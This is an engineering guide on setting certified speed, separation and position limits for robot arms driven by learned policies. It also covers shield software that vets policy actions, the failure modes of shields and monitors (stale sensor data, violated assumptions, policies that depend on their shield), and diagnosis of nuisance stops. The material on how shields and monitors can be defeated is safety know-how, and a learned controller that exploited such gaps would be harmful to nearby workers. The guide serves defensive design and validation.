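According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 edition of Part 2 fully absorbed the technical specification and made previously supplementary methods mandatory. ISO now covers SSM in clause 5.14.5 and the separation distance in Annex L. That annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it. The six terms above use the technical specification's notation, so the integrator should take the exact symbols and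 conditions from Annex L.

Part 2 also cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, so only that edition applies, although ISO has since revised it. The revision renames the intrusion distance "reaching distance" and changes some of its values, which affects the example below.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m per second and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react. The tool moves at 1.0 m per second and needs 0.3 seconds to stop. If it brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half its initial speed, a simplification that *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* also uses. The first three terms are then:

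S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
S_r = 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
S_s = ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m

They add up to 0.89 m. At 0.25 m per second with a stop of 0.1 seconds, they come to 0.36 m.

C and Z_d depend on the sensor. In DGUV's examples, a sensor that reliably detects objects 55 mm wide will detect an upper arm but can miss the forearm and hand, so C is 388 mm. A sensor that needs 70 mm can miss the whole arm, so C rises to 850 mm. DGUV sets Z_d to 50 mm for the person's position plus the detectable object size, which gives 105 mm for the finer sensor and 120 mm for the coarser one.

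The LiDAR study gives a typical Z_r of 0.1 mm and treats it as negligible. That is reasonable for the arm's own precision, but Universal Robots states a tolerance of 40 mm for its tool position limit, and the example uses this more cautious value.

| Part of the distance | 1.0 m/s, 0.3 s stop | 0.25 m/s, 0.1 s stop |
|---|---|---|
| S_h + S_r + S_s | 0.89 m | 0.36 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r, 55 mm sensor | 0.53 m | 0.53 m |
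| **Total, 55 mm sensor** | **1.42 m** | **0.89 m** |
| C + Z_d + Z_r, 70 mm sensor | 1.01 m | 1.01 m |
| **Total, 70 mm sensor** | **1.90 m** | **1.37 m** |

Moving at a quarter of the speed reduces the required separation by 0.53 m. Most of this reduction (0.32 m) comes from the person's movement, because a shorter stop gives them less time to approach. The finer sensor reduces the separation by 0.48 m without slowing the robot. However, its 388 mm allowance comes from the revised ISO 13855. The 2010 edition had no separate rule for sensors with a resolution between 40 and 55 mm, so an integrator who uses the smaller allowance should justify it in the risk assessment.

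The reaction time must also be a worst-case value. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional safety standards require worst-case software execution times and an allowance for hardware faults. If a person-detection program usually takes 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 200, the extra 150 milliseconds add 0.39 m to the required distance when the robot moves at 1.0 m per second. The same study leaves out S_s because its framework is designed to slow the robot early enough to avoid stopping. An integrator setting a safety limit needs that term because the arm has to stop whenever slowing down is not enough.

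### From distance to speed limit

Often the layout fixes the distance and the integrator has to find the speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual solution, which in slightly rearranged form is:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking deceleration, T is the reaction time, and C is the sum of the fixed allowances. For a Universal Robots UR10e arm, Parma and colleagues used a = 2.5 m/s², T = 0.15 s, v_h = 1.6 m/s and C = 0.25 m. With these values, the robot may move at up to 1.02 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away and up to 0.56 m/s at 1 m, and it must stand still at 0.49 m.

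The permitted speed is very sensitive to C. Raising C from 0.25 m to the 1.01 m of the coarser sensor above reduces the permitted speed at 1.5 m from 1.02 to 0.29 m per second. Parma and colleagues tracked 18 points on the person's body, which may justify a smaller allowance than for a sensor that only detects large objects, but using their value in a cell with a different sensor would be a serious mistake.

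If no safety-rated sensor measures the distance continuously, the integrator has to use a fixed speed. The integrator can simply measure the separation from the edge of the space the robot can reach rather than from the arm itself. DGUV does this for a cylindrical zone around a robot. With an overall response time of 0.3 seconds, the detection field has to extend 973 mm beyond the robot's reach with the 55 mm sensor and 1,450 mm with the 70 mm sensor. These distances do not include the robot's own travel, so the reachable space must already include any overshoot. This takes up more floor space, but it suits a policy well because it does not depend on where the arm is when a person arrives.

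A larger field permits a higher speed, but Bajrami and colleagues note that more people then walk into it by accident, and each stop reduces output. A smaller field requires a lower speed or harder braking. Heavy robots often cannot brake harder without overloading the drive, the fixture or the workpiece, so they have to move more slowly. If the task requires people to come closer than any SSM distance allows, the integrator has to use PFL and derive the speed from injury thresholds.

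### What the tolerances mean for the setting

Universal Robots gives tolerances of 50 mm per second for tool speed and 40 mm for tool position. Unless it guarantees that these errors never take the robot past a set limit, the integrator should assume that the true speed or position can exceed the limit by these amounts.

If the risk assessment allows at most 250 mm per second, the integrator should therefore set the limit to 200 mm per second. A setting of 250 could allow 300 mm per second, which is 20% more speed and 44% more kinetic energy. At a limit of 1.0 m per second, the same 50 mm per second tolerance adds only 5% to the speed. The integrator can instead keep the setting and use the higher speed in the distance formula, which lengthens the protective distance by about 4 cm in both cases worked out above. The motion generator's own speed limit must be lower than the safety setting,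 or it will keep triggering stops.

For position, the integrator works inwards from the point that nothing may pass. Suppose this is a plane 1,000 mm from the robot's base, and the held part extends 120 mm beyond the tool centre point:

1,000 − 120 − 40 = 840 mm

The safety plane for the tool centre point should then be at 840 mm, if the robot starts to stop early enough not to cross it. If the robot only reacts after crossing, as ABB's does, the stopping travel must also be subtracted. With the reaction and braking distances from the example (0.10 and 0.15 m), this puts the plane at 590 mm. A fixed program that always slows down near the boundary would need a smaller stopping allowance, but the integrator cannot assume that a policy will slow down.

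### What a tool or elbow limit misses

Most of an arm lies between the points the monitor checks. According to Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions*, a safety plane restricts either the tool alone or the tool and the elbow. The forearm housing, a cable loop or the far end of a long workpiece may cross the plane while the tool and elbow stay behind it.

Speed limits have the same gap. If the arm turns a panel around the tool centre point at 1.5 radians per second while that point stays still, the monitored tool speed is zero. But a corner of the panel 0.5 m away moves at 0.75 m per second, and a wrist joint 0.3 m behind the tool centre point moves at 0.45 m per second. An engineer writing a fixed program can see this motion and judge whether anyone stands near that corner. A policy might make the same turn anywhere in the envelope, because a tool speed limit does not restrict it.

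Integrators can close much of the gap by monitoring extra points. According to its data sheet, ABB's SafeMove supports up to four tools, each with a tool centre point and up to eight further points, enough for the corners of a box. If the integrator draws a box around the gripper and part, and the monitor keeps all eight corners behind a flat safety plane, everything inside the box stays behind it too. Monitoring the corners also limits the speed of everything in the box if the monitor can calculate each corner's speed, since no point in a rigid box moves faster than its fastest corner. The box has to fit the largest part the policy could pick up, held in the worst orientation, and it does not cover a part that bends or slips.

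For the rest of the arm, the integrator can limit the joints. DGUV advises that, depending on the hazard, individual axes may need monitoring as well as the tool. Joint speed limits cap the speed of every point on the arm. This cap is calculated with the same sum as the stopping distance, but with joint speeds in place of angles. Joint position limits can exclude postures in which the elbow sticks out towards the operator. Both types of limit also exclude some harmless postures and movements, so the integrator should check that the policy can still do its job within the limits.

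### One envelope or several limit sets

With one fixed envelope, the integrator calculates and tests a single worst case without needing to know the policy's goal. The limits required for the most restrictive phase then apply to the whole task. An arm that spends 10 seconds of each minute handing a part to a person has to move slowly for the other 50 seconds as well.

Using several limit sets avoids this. ABB's data sheet lists eight sets of axis limits and eight safe inputs for activating functions. For example, an arm might pick parts from a bin at the back of the cell at 1.0 m per second and hand them to a person at the front at 0.25 m per second. The integrator can tie the lower speed limit to the front zone, so that it applies whenever the arm's measured position is in that zone. The arm then cannot move fast near the person, even if the policy misjudges which phase of the task it is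 in.

Switching to reduced settings based on a person's position takes more room. On Universal Robots' arms, an external switch can take 500 milliseconds, during which a person walks 0.8 m and the arm covers up to 0.5 m. The scanner therefore has to detect the person at 2.19 m to leave the 0.89 m needed at low speed once the switch is complete. Stopping the arm from full speed requires only 1.42 m, so a slow-down zone is only worthwhile if the cell has the space for it.

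Each limit set needs its own calculation, and each change between sets needs its own test from the worst pose. Four sets have twelve possible changes. Bajrami and colleagues chose among a small number of configurations because acceptance testing has to cover every one. They also found companies reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Planning two or three limit sets before acceptance is therefore easier than adding one later.

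### Validating the limits on the robot

The tests should use a program written for the purpose, because the policy might not reach the worst poses during the measurements. The program moves the arm, carrying the heaviest part, to each of the extreme combinations from step 3, where the integrator triggers a stop. The stops are worth repeating after an hour of continuous work, when the brakes are warm. The integrator should use the longest stop rather than the average.

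ISO defines the overall system response time as the interval between the actuation of the sensing function and the intended risk reduction. The integrator therefore measures from the moment a test object enters the detection field until the arm stops moving. Measuring from the controller's stop command would leave out the delays in the sensor and wiring.

Random tests are a useful addition, since the integrator may have guessed wrong about which pose is worst. If 300 stops from random poses and speeds all stay within the assumed distance, the integrator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such stops would exceed it. This is a weaker guarantee than the upper bound, because the poses a policy produces are not random and might often be the ones with longer stopping distances.

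The integrator then drives the arm toward each zone boundary at the highest permitted speed, carrying the largest part, and measures the furthest point that the arm, tool or part reaches. If a measurement exceeds the value used in the calculation, the integrator has to tighten the limit or enlarge the distance and test again.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition sets requirements for checksums and for verifying the configuration of safety functions. The instruction handbook must also give response times and, for SSM, the stopping distances and the number of people the application allows for. The checksum shows whether anyone has changed the settings since acceptance, but it does not detect worn brakes. The user should therefore repeat the longest stop at regular intervals and compare it with the original measurement.

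## Adding a software shield inside the certified limits

A safety monitor with well-chosen limits protects people whatever the policy commands, but it responds only to measured motion, so it cannot reject a bad command before the arm starts to carry it out. A shield can reject such a command. It is software that checks each of the policy's actions before or during execution and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. An integrator can run it as ordinary software inside the limits that the monitor enforces.

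### The original idea

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, took the shield from research on conventional control software and applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. They generate the shield from a specification of what must never happen and a simplified model of every way the surroundings might respond to each action.

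The algorithm works backwards from the forbidden states. It marks every state from which the surroundings could force the robot into a forbidden state whatever the policy does, then every state from which they could force it into a marked state, and repeats this last step until it finds no new states. The shield allows any action that is certain to avoid the marked states.

A water tank in the same study shows why a shield must act before a limit is reached. The level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, while between zero and one flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add six litres before it can close, enough to bring a tank at 94 litres to its limit. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because an alarm at 99 would come too late. An arm near a person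 presents a similar problem because it needs time to brake.

The tank has 602 states, counting the state of the valve rule, which is few enough to list. An arm that moves continuously on six joints near a moving person has far too many to list, so shields for arms check each motion while the robot runs.

Shields also differ in how strong a guarantee they give. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes absolute and probabilistic shields. An absolute shield guards against the worst behavior its model of the surroundings allows. A probabilistic shield accepts an action if the risk of harm within a set number of steps stays below a threshold. In the paper's drone simulation, thresholds of 3% and 5% over 20 steps let the drone fly between two buildings, while a threshold of zero made it take a longer route. The shield recalculates this risk from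 the current state at every step, so a policy can repeatedly take small permitted risks that add up to more than the threshold. For a robot working next to a person, an integrator would want an absolute shield, which requires firm bounds on how people can move.

### Blocking, replacing and projecting an action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts shields by how they handle unsafe actions. For example, the policy might command the tool to move towards a person at 0.8 m per second when the shield can verify only speeds up to 0.5 m per second.

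- **Blocking**, which they call masking, removes the unsafe options beforehand. The policy chooses among speeds up to 0.5 m per second.
- **Replacing** discards the command and substitutes a verified action, such as braking to a stop.
- **Projecting** executes the verified action closest to the command, here 0.5 m per second in the same direction.

Blocking lets the policy choose among safe actions, but the shield has to compute a large set of them at every moment, which is hard with six joints. Projection changes the command least, but usually requires solving an optimisation problem in every control cycle. Replacement needs only one safe alternative. Krasowski and colleagues consider a prepared failsafe controller the only feasible replacement when there is too little time to compute a set of safe actions.

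In tests, all three methods kept an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Both tasks are much simpler than moving an arm around a person, so the ranking may not carry over. Replacement keeps its practical advantage on a fixed arm, because the arm can nearly always fall back on stopping.

With any of these methods, the shield may reject harmless actions, but it must never accept a harmful one. This requires a model that covers everything the real robot and its surroundings can do. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant, and their guarantees do not apply where nobody can build one.

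### A shield for a robot arm, step by step

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed a replacement shield for a six-joint arm mounted on a table where a person works. The policy chooses a new target posture every 200 milliseconds. A person's hand could move 40 cm in that time, so a shield that checked each action only once would have to be extremely cautious. Theirs checks every 4 milliseconds, or 50 times per action. While the arm carries out one short step, the shield prepares the next:

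1. It computes the next step of the intended motion towards the policy's target.
2. It appends a failsafe trajectory, which continues along the same path but brakes to a complete stop.
3. It predicts every position that any part of the arm, and any part of the person, could reach before the arm stands still.
4. If the two sets of positions never overlap, the arm executes the intended step. Otherwise it follows the failsafe trajectory that the shield verified earlier.

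To make step 3 fast, the shield encloses the robot's links and the person's body parts in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. The person's capsules grow with the time the arm needs to stop, because the person could move in any direction. The shield then only has to check whether any of the robot's capsules touches one of the person's.

The appended stop is essential because a motion can respect every constraint during the current step and still make a later collision inevitable. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* explained this a year earlier, in 2021. Its method let a learned motion run only if a verified braking trajectory could follow it, and also worked on a real industrial robot.

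Hard braking keeps the predictions from becoming too pessimistic. Thumm and Althoff limit joint acceleration to 2 rad/s² in normal motion but allow 10 rad/s² on the failsafe trajectory. Their limits on acceleration and on how quickly it may change imply that a joint turning at the top speed of 2 rad/s needs about 0.23 seconds to stop on the failsafe trajectory, compared with about 1.1 seconds under the normal limits. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.45 m in the shorter time and 2.3 m in the longer, so with gentle braking the arm could hardly move while anyone was at the table.

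### Why the arm stays safe, and what the proof assumes

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose a verified way to stop is available at the start of some cycle. If the new plan passes the check, the arm takes one step and can then use the new failsafe trajectory. If the plan fails, the arm follows the old failsafe trajectory, which the shield does not need to check again because the earlier check covered everything the person could do before the arm stopped. Either way, a verified way to stop is available at the start of the next cycle, so one is always available while the robot runs.

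This argument depends on several assumptions about the person, the robot and the computer, but none about the policy, so the integrator does not have to understand the policy's weights or trust its training.

| Assumption | How it could fail in a real cell |
|---|---|
| No part of a person's body moves faster than 2 m per second | Someone stumbles or throws out an arm |
| Sensors locate every body part within a known error | A cabinet hides a second person |
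| The arm follows the planned path and brakes as predicted | The payload is heavier than the controller's setting |
| The capsules enclose the arm and everything it carries | The policy picks up an unusually long part |
| The check finishes in time | Another program delays the computer |

The speed bound comes from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 and is higher than the walking speed of 1.6 m/s, but it is still an assumption about ordinary behaviour. The assumption of exact tracking is easier to relax, because Thumm and Althoff point to an existing method that allows for deviations from the path.

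Checks took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop, well within a 4-millisecond cycle. An occasional check could still be late, but the integrator can make such delays harmless by having the robot automatically start the old failsafe trajectory whenever a result is missing.

The assumption about sensing is probably the hardest to satisfy. Thumm and Althoff suggest a motion capture system, which would be awkward in a factory if workers had to wear markers. Their method also works with light curtains, but the robot must move more cautiously because light curtains give less information about where the person is.

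"Safe" here means only that the arm is stationary before anyone can touch it. A person may still walk into the stopped arm, and the proof does not cover sharp or hot objects in the gripper.

### Results in simulation

Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the shield and one without it in simulation, using a motion capture recording of a person who walks up to the table and works with a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 cm in each direction and the starting time by up to a second. Each training run had 6,000 episodes of at most 100 policy actions.

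In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random postures. The shield reduced dangerous collisions with the person from about 20% of episodes to zero. The shielded and unshielded policies both eventually reached about 65% of their goals, although the unshielded one learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded episodes ended when the simulated person walked into the stationary arm. The other 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

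In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of them during the second half. Only the shielded policy learned to get around the person, perhaps because a collision ended the episode and the shield let the policy continue long enough to find another route.

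The absence of dangerous collisions shows that the program worked as proved in a simulation that met the proof's assumptions. It is weak evidence that those assumptions hold outside the simulation, because the simulator supplied the person's position and every episode replayed the same recording. The policy could still learn useful behaviour while the shield kept interrupting it, which is the more informative result.

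### Stopping before contact or slowing down for it

A robot that always stops before contact cannot hand anything to a person. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) addresses this in a simulated test suite with eight collaborative tasks and seven robot models. The suite includes SaRA shield, a tool that applies the same failsafe method in two modes. In the default SSM mode, the arm stops before a possible collision. In the PFL mode, used for the two handover tasks, the arm slows to 5 mm per second before it can touch the person. In both modes, the arm may move at full speed if the check finds no possible contact.

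At 5 mm per second, a fiftieth of the 250 mm per second that the robot standard allows as reduced speed, the impact itself would be negligible. Thumm and colleagues describe the contact as painless and in line with a 2021 draft of ISO 10218-1. However, the mode limits speed before contact but not force afterwards. If the arm trapped a hand against the table and kept moving for two seconds, it would squeeze the hand by another centimetre. A real handover would still need the certified force limit.

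The suite also checks for collisions with fixed objects and between parts of the robot. It runs this check only once per policy action because fixed objects do not move. If the action fails, the suite draws random actions until one passes. Only the separate, faster check covers people.

### The AI Safety Envelope

Most shields in this literature come from universities, but the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed the AI Safety Envelope for Hitachi in an industrial project. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes the project. In the test case, a simulated arm moves a workpiece to a goal while a worker enters its space in different ways. A planner trained by reinforcement learning chooses the arm's trajectory.

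Fraunhofer IKS started from a list of general risk factors for AI components rather than from a proof. Its engineers judged which factors affected this system and chose a countermeasure for each. Together, these self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures form the envelope. The team then ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and measured how often a scenario ended safely and how often the arm completed its task.

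Every measure raised the safety rate, and combining them raised it further. But the envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely without it, which lowered the success rate. Fraunhofer IKS considers the loss of productivity acceptable. Its account gives neither rate, so an integrator cannot tell how much productivity was lost or how many unsafe scenarios remained. The safety rate is also an average over the scenarios the team chose, so it does not guarantee safety in any particular scenario, whereas a proof would if its assumptions held.

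### Shields for general-purpose policies

Researchers have since turned to policies that perform many tasks, often from camera images and a written instruction. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a safety layer that could constrain the actions of any such policy. The layer uses ATACOM, which constructs a set of safe actions for the policy to choose from.

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) reports trials of a safety layer with Octo, a general-purpose robot policy. Average success on the manipulation tasks was similar with and without the layer, but with it, success was higher in an easy fruit-picking task and noticeably lower in a hard object-picking task. A shield can therefore work with a large policy not designed for it, though it may reduce success on difficult tasks.

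At least in its original form, ATACOM gives a weaker guarantee than a failsafe trajectory. Its developers explained in AIhub's *robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications* (2021) that it ensures safety at each step but not in the long term. Their example was an animal that avoids each predator until the group has surrounded it. Similarly, an arm might dodge a person at every step and still end up boxed in. Thumm and Althoff avoid this problem by treating standstill as safe and always keeping a verified way to stop.

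Other recent shields are learned. For systems with many degrees of freedom, *FAITH* (2026) trains one network to estimate whether an action is safe and another to correct it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches near the policy's proposed action for one that is safe according to a learned estimate, and switches to a learned fallback if it finds none. A learned fallback makes sense for a walking robot, which may fall over if it stops. A fixed arm can simply stop instead, and a learned shield would give the integrator a second network whose failure modes nobody can list.

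Evidence from physical arms has been scarce. Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 47 studies that offered hard guarantees, and only three concerned robotic manipulation. Two of those three included physical experiments. An integrator who wants to use a shield today should therefore expect to do most of the validation on the actual robot.

### How a shield differs from a safety monitor

The table compares a shield like Thumm and Althoff's with a typical safety monitor.

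| | Shield | Safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The planned motion, the arm's state and people's measured positions | The arm's measured motion, sometimes force, and safety-rated inputs |
| When it acts | Before a step that it cannot verify | When measured motion reaches or approaches a limit |
| What it does | Substitutes another action, often braking along the path, and lets the arm resume once a new plan passes | Slows or stops the arm, and may cut power |
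| What supports it | A proof about a model, plus tests of the program | Certified design and hardware with a calculated PFH |

The shield uses more information and can respond more gently, but it relies on more things that can go wrong. Suppose a camera freezes while a person is 3 m away. The person walks up to the arm, but the shield keeps using the old position and approves every step of the arm's motion. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the measured position is current is false. Koenighofer and colleagues similarly note that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

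### When a shield would count as a safety function

A shield can be ordinary software if the certified limits reduce the risk enough without it. If the integrator relies on the shield in the risk assessment, for example to justify letting people come closer to the robot, it becomes a safety function and needs the reliability required of one.

The proof does not supply that reliability. It concerns an algorithm and a model, whereas the cell contains a program that may have bugs, running on a computer that may break down. To turn Thumm and Althoff's design into a safety function, a manufacturer would have to assure at least four parts of it:

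- **Sensing.** Safety-rated sensors would have to detect everyone in the area and guarantee a maximum position error. They would also have to report their own faults, including a frozen image.
- **Software.** The manufacturer would have to develop the checking program under a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508 and establish its longest execution time.
- **Hardware.** The computer would need fault detection, and usually a second channel, so that the manufacturer could calculate a PFH.
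- **Stopping.** The failsafe trajectory runs through the ordinary motion controller. If that controller fails, the safety part must be able to stop the arm by itself, within the distance that the shield assumed.

The policy and the trajectory planner could remain uncertified as long as they could not interfere with the check, because a bad plan would fail it. The check compares capsules, which is simple geometry and much more realistic to certify than a neural network. Certified sensing of individual body parts is the harder problem.

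Testing cannot replace this work. A manufacturer would need about 6.8 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or more than 770 years of continuous operation, to demonstrate the draft robot standard's PFH limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence.

### Using the two as layers

With an uncertified shield, the integrator first sets the certified limits as if the shield did not exist, then sets the shield's own limits slightly inside them. For example, if the monitor stops the arm when the tool exceeds 1.0 m/s, the shield might keep the tool below 0.9 m/s. In normal operation, the shield corrects the policy and the monitor rarely has to act. If the shield fails, the arm reaches the certified limits more often, and the monitor stops it. Control engineers have long used a related design, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller backs up a complex one.

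The integrator should not loosen the monitor's limits or accept a less reliable monitor because the system has a shield. If a shield reduces violations from one a day to one a month, the earlier formula for a monitor tested once a year gives a hazardous event rate only about 8% lower. Claiming that small reduction would also make the shield part of the safety case.

An ordinary shield also cannot allow the close cooperation shown in the simulations. In the earlier SSM example, the monitor must stop an arm moving at 1.0 m per second when a person comes within 1.42 m, even if the shield has verified that the arm could safely continue. A shield is more useful in a PFL cell, where it can help avoid contact. It can also protect things the monitor does not cover, such as fixtures and the far end of a long workpiece.

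### Whether a policy comes to rely on its shield

A policy trained with a shield may never experience the consequences of its own mistakes. If it receives the reward for the shield's replacement action, it receives no penalty for proposing an unsafe one. Even with a penalty, it may keep proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore concluded that a shield that corrects actions has to remain active after training.

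*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of the game Snake. The researchers trained four policies, two of them with a penalty for every action the shield blocked, and ran each for 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it.

| How the policy trained | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | 870 | 913 |
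| With a strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| With a strict shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| With a permissive shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

When the shield was removed, the policy that had trained with it won 208 fewer games, while the policy that had trained without it won 43 fewer. Penalties for risky actions reduced the dependence on the shield but did not eliminate it. The researchers suggest that such a penalty teaches the policy less than an actual crash. Snake is very different from factory work, but the mechanism does not depend on the game, and a policy for a robot arm could develop the same weakness.

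With the shield on, the four policies performed about equally well. In other experiments, policies trained with a shield did better. The Snake researchers had earlier tested a simpler learning method, keeping the shield on during play. The policy trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games, and the one trained without it won 54. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) also found that policies trained with a shield outperformed those given one only after training, on control problems such as cruise control and an oil pump.

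*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with an ideal shield, which prevents every violation and restricts nothing else, leads to the best policy that the safety constraint permits. Real shields also block some safe actions, so some performance is lost.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that a policy may become dependent on its shield, but does not treat this as a problem if the shield stays on. That is reasonable for performance, but an integrator also has to plan for the shield failing. A simple precaution is to route every command through the shield and stop the arm if the shield no longer responds. This catches a crash, but not a shield that keeps running on a frozen camera image.

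A policy's dependence on its shield does not weaken protection against hazards that the certified limits cover. The integrator has already assumed that the policy may command anything and hit the limits constantly, so a policy that behaves worse without its shield only causes more stops. Dependence is dangerous where the shield alone prevents the harm, for instance by keeping a sharp workpiece pointed away from people at a speed the monitor allows. To find such cases, the integrator can run the policy with the shield switched off, first in simulation and then in an empty, fenced cell, and look for harmful motions that do not trigger the monitor. Each one needs a certified limit, a physical guard or a change to the task. The test is worth repeating after any change to the shield, because a policy adapted to the old shield may behave differently with the new one. *Turning Safety into Competence*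 treats using the same shield in training and operation as critical.

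## Measuring and reducing unnecessary protective stops

A shield can keep most of a policy's commands inside the certified limits, but some motion will still reach those limits, and people will still walk into the detection field. Many of the resulting stops are nuisance stops, which protect nobody. The remedy depends on the cause, so the integrator has to sort the stops by cause before trying to reduce them.

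### Why the arm runs into its limits

In some poses, called singularities, two joints line up and the arm can no longer move its tool in every direction. Near such a pose, a joint may have to turn very fast to keep even a slow tool on its path. Suppose the tool moves in a straight line at 0.25 m per second past the vertical axis of the base joint. When the tool is closest to the axis, the base has to turn at roughly the tool speed divided by the distance between them, which is 0.5 radians per second at half a metre and 5 at five centimetres. A joint limit of 3 radians per second would stop the arm in the second case, even though the tool never sped up. According to Universal Robots' *Protective Stop Service Note* (2020), this problem does not occur with commands that move the joints directly instead of guiding the tool along a line. A policy that outputs joint angles therefore has an advantage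 over one that outputs tool positions.

Jumps between successive outputs are more typical of learned motion. A policy may output a path to the left of an obstacle and then, 50 milliseconds later, one to the right. Changing the commanded speed by 0.2 m/s over those 50 milliseconds requires an acceleration of 4 m/s², but making the same change within a single 2-millisecond controller cycle requires 100 m/s². Fixed programs can cause similar stops. Universal Robots warns that a program that keeps checking a condition during a fast move may suddenly switch to its next section, and that the abrupt change of direction can trigger a stop.

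An arm may also exceed a limit even when its commands stay within it, because the arm does not follow them exactly. If the policy commands 0.98 m/s and the arm overshoots by 3%, the monitor measures 1.01 m/s, which is above its limit of 1.0 m/s, and triggers a protective stop. A wrong payload setting makes these errors larger because the controller then applies the wrong torque.

Zone boundaries cause unnecessary protective stops when the shortest path runs along them. A planner that minimises distance adds no clearance from the boundary, so a tracking error of a few millimetres can carry the tool across it.

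People set off the remaining stops by approaching the arm. The policy affects these only through where it puts the arm and when.

### Reading the logs

A robot's log entries help separate these causes. Universal Robots' *C191 Safety system violation* lists separate codes for joint speed, tool speed, tool position and other limits. The company's *Error Codes Directory* also has entries for a failed path check and for a target speed that doesn't match the target position, both of which could point to jumps in the commands. ABB lists a "servo-lag" event, which may mean a collision but is also worth checking when the arm trails its commands.

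| Cause | Likely entry on a Universal Robots arm | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Surge near a singularity | Joint speed limit violated | Normal tool speed, and the same joint and pose each time |
| Jump between outputs | Target speed does not match target position, or a torque-jump warning | A new policy output just before the stop |
| Tracking overshoot | Joint deviates from path, or tool speed limit violated | Commanded speed inside the limit, measured speed outside it |
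| Path grazing a boundary | Tool position limit violated | A violation of a few millimetres, often at the same plane |
| Person approaching | Safeguard stop from a scanner or light curtain | Arm within all its limits, and times that match deliveries or breaks |

A log entry records which limit triggered the stop, but not the cause. For a joint that exceeded its speed limit, for example, Universal Robots' *C283 Safety system* first suggests checking the payload and centre of gravity. Some stops are unrelated to motion, such as when a protective device's two signal channels change more than 48 milliseconds apart, which can stop the robot. The integrator should therefore save the last few seconds of commanded and measured motion with every stop, along with the active limit set, the payload setting, the policy version and any measured positions of people.

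Without those positions, nobody can tell later whether a stop was a nuisance. Even with them, it is a judgement, because a person walking past 1.3 m away might have turned towards the arm. It is safer to count a stop as a nuisance only if nobody could have reached the arm before it could have stopped.

Warnings that do not stop the arm are also useful. Universal Robots' *Annual Cobot Performance Check*, a sample report, shows 1,494 warnings about jumps in joint torque in less than two weeks. The company attributes such jumps to sudden large changes in the target trajectory's acceleration, and offers a script command that pauses the robot at each warning so that an engineer can see which motion caused it.

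Lowering a limit is another way to find motions that nearly exceed it. Universal Robots' *Preventive actions for error code “C153 Protective Stop”* recommends temporarily reducing the force limit, noting where the arm stops, slowing those motions down and then restoring the limit. With a learned policy, the integrator has to run many cycles at the lower limit because the arm's path may vary between cycles.

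### How often a policy will stop the arm

A policy running at 20 commands a second issues 72,000 an hour. If 99.99% of commands stay within the limits, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach, the arm still stops 7.2 times an hour on average. At 1 in a million, it stops about once every 14 hours.

In practice breaches tend to cluster, because a policy that misjudges a shiny part will probably misjudge it in the next image as well. Suppose breaches come in runs of ten commands, with the same overall rate of 1 in 10,000. The monitor stops the arm at the first command of each run, so there are 0.72 stops an hour instead of 7.2. But the part is still there when the arm restarts, and the policy may breach the limit again immediately. Staff could then see no stops for most of a shift, followed by ten in a row.

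Hourly counts show whether protective stops occur independently or cluster around a particular cause. If breaches were independent and averaged 7.2 an hour, fewer than one hour in a hundred would have 15 or more stops, and hours with none would be rarer still. A log with many stop-free hours and a few with very many stops shows that something particular, such as a batch of parts or the afternoon sun, is causing them.

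Clustering also makes short trials misleading. If stops were independent, about 42 hours without one would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 14 hours. But if they depend on lighting and parts, a trial of that length with the same lighting and parts provides very little evidence about the next batch. The trial has to cover the conditions the cell will meet, and the integrator should report results separately for each.

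### What the stops cost

Six stops per running hour at 90 seconds each add nine minutes of downtime to every 60 minutes of work. Availability is then 60/69, or 87%. The general formula is

availability = 1 / (1 + nt/3600)

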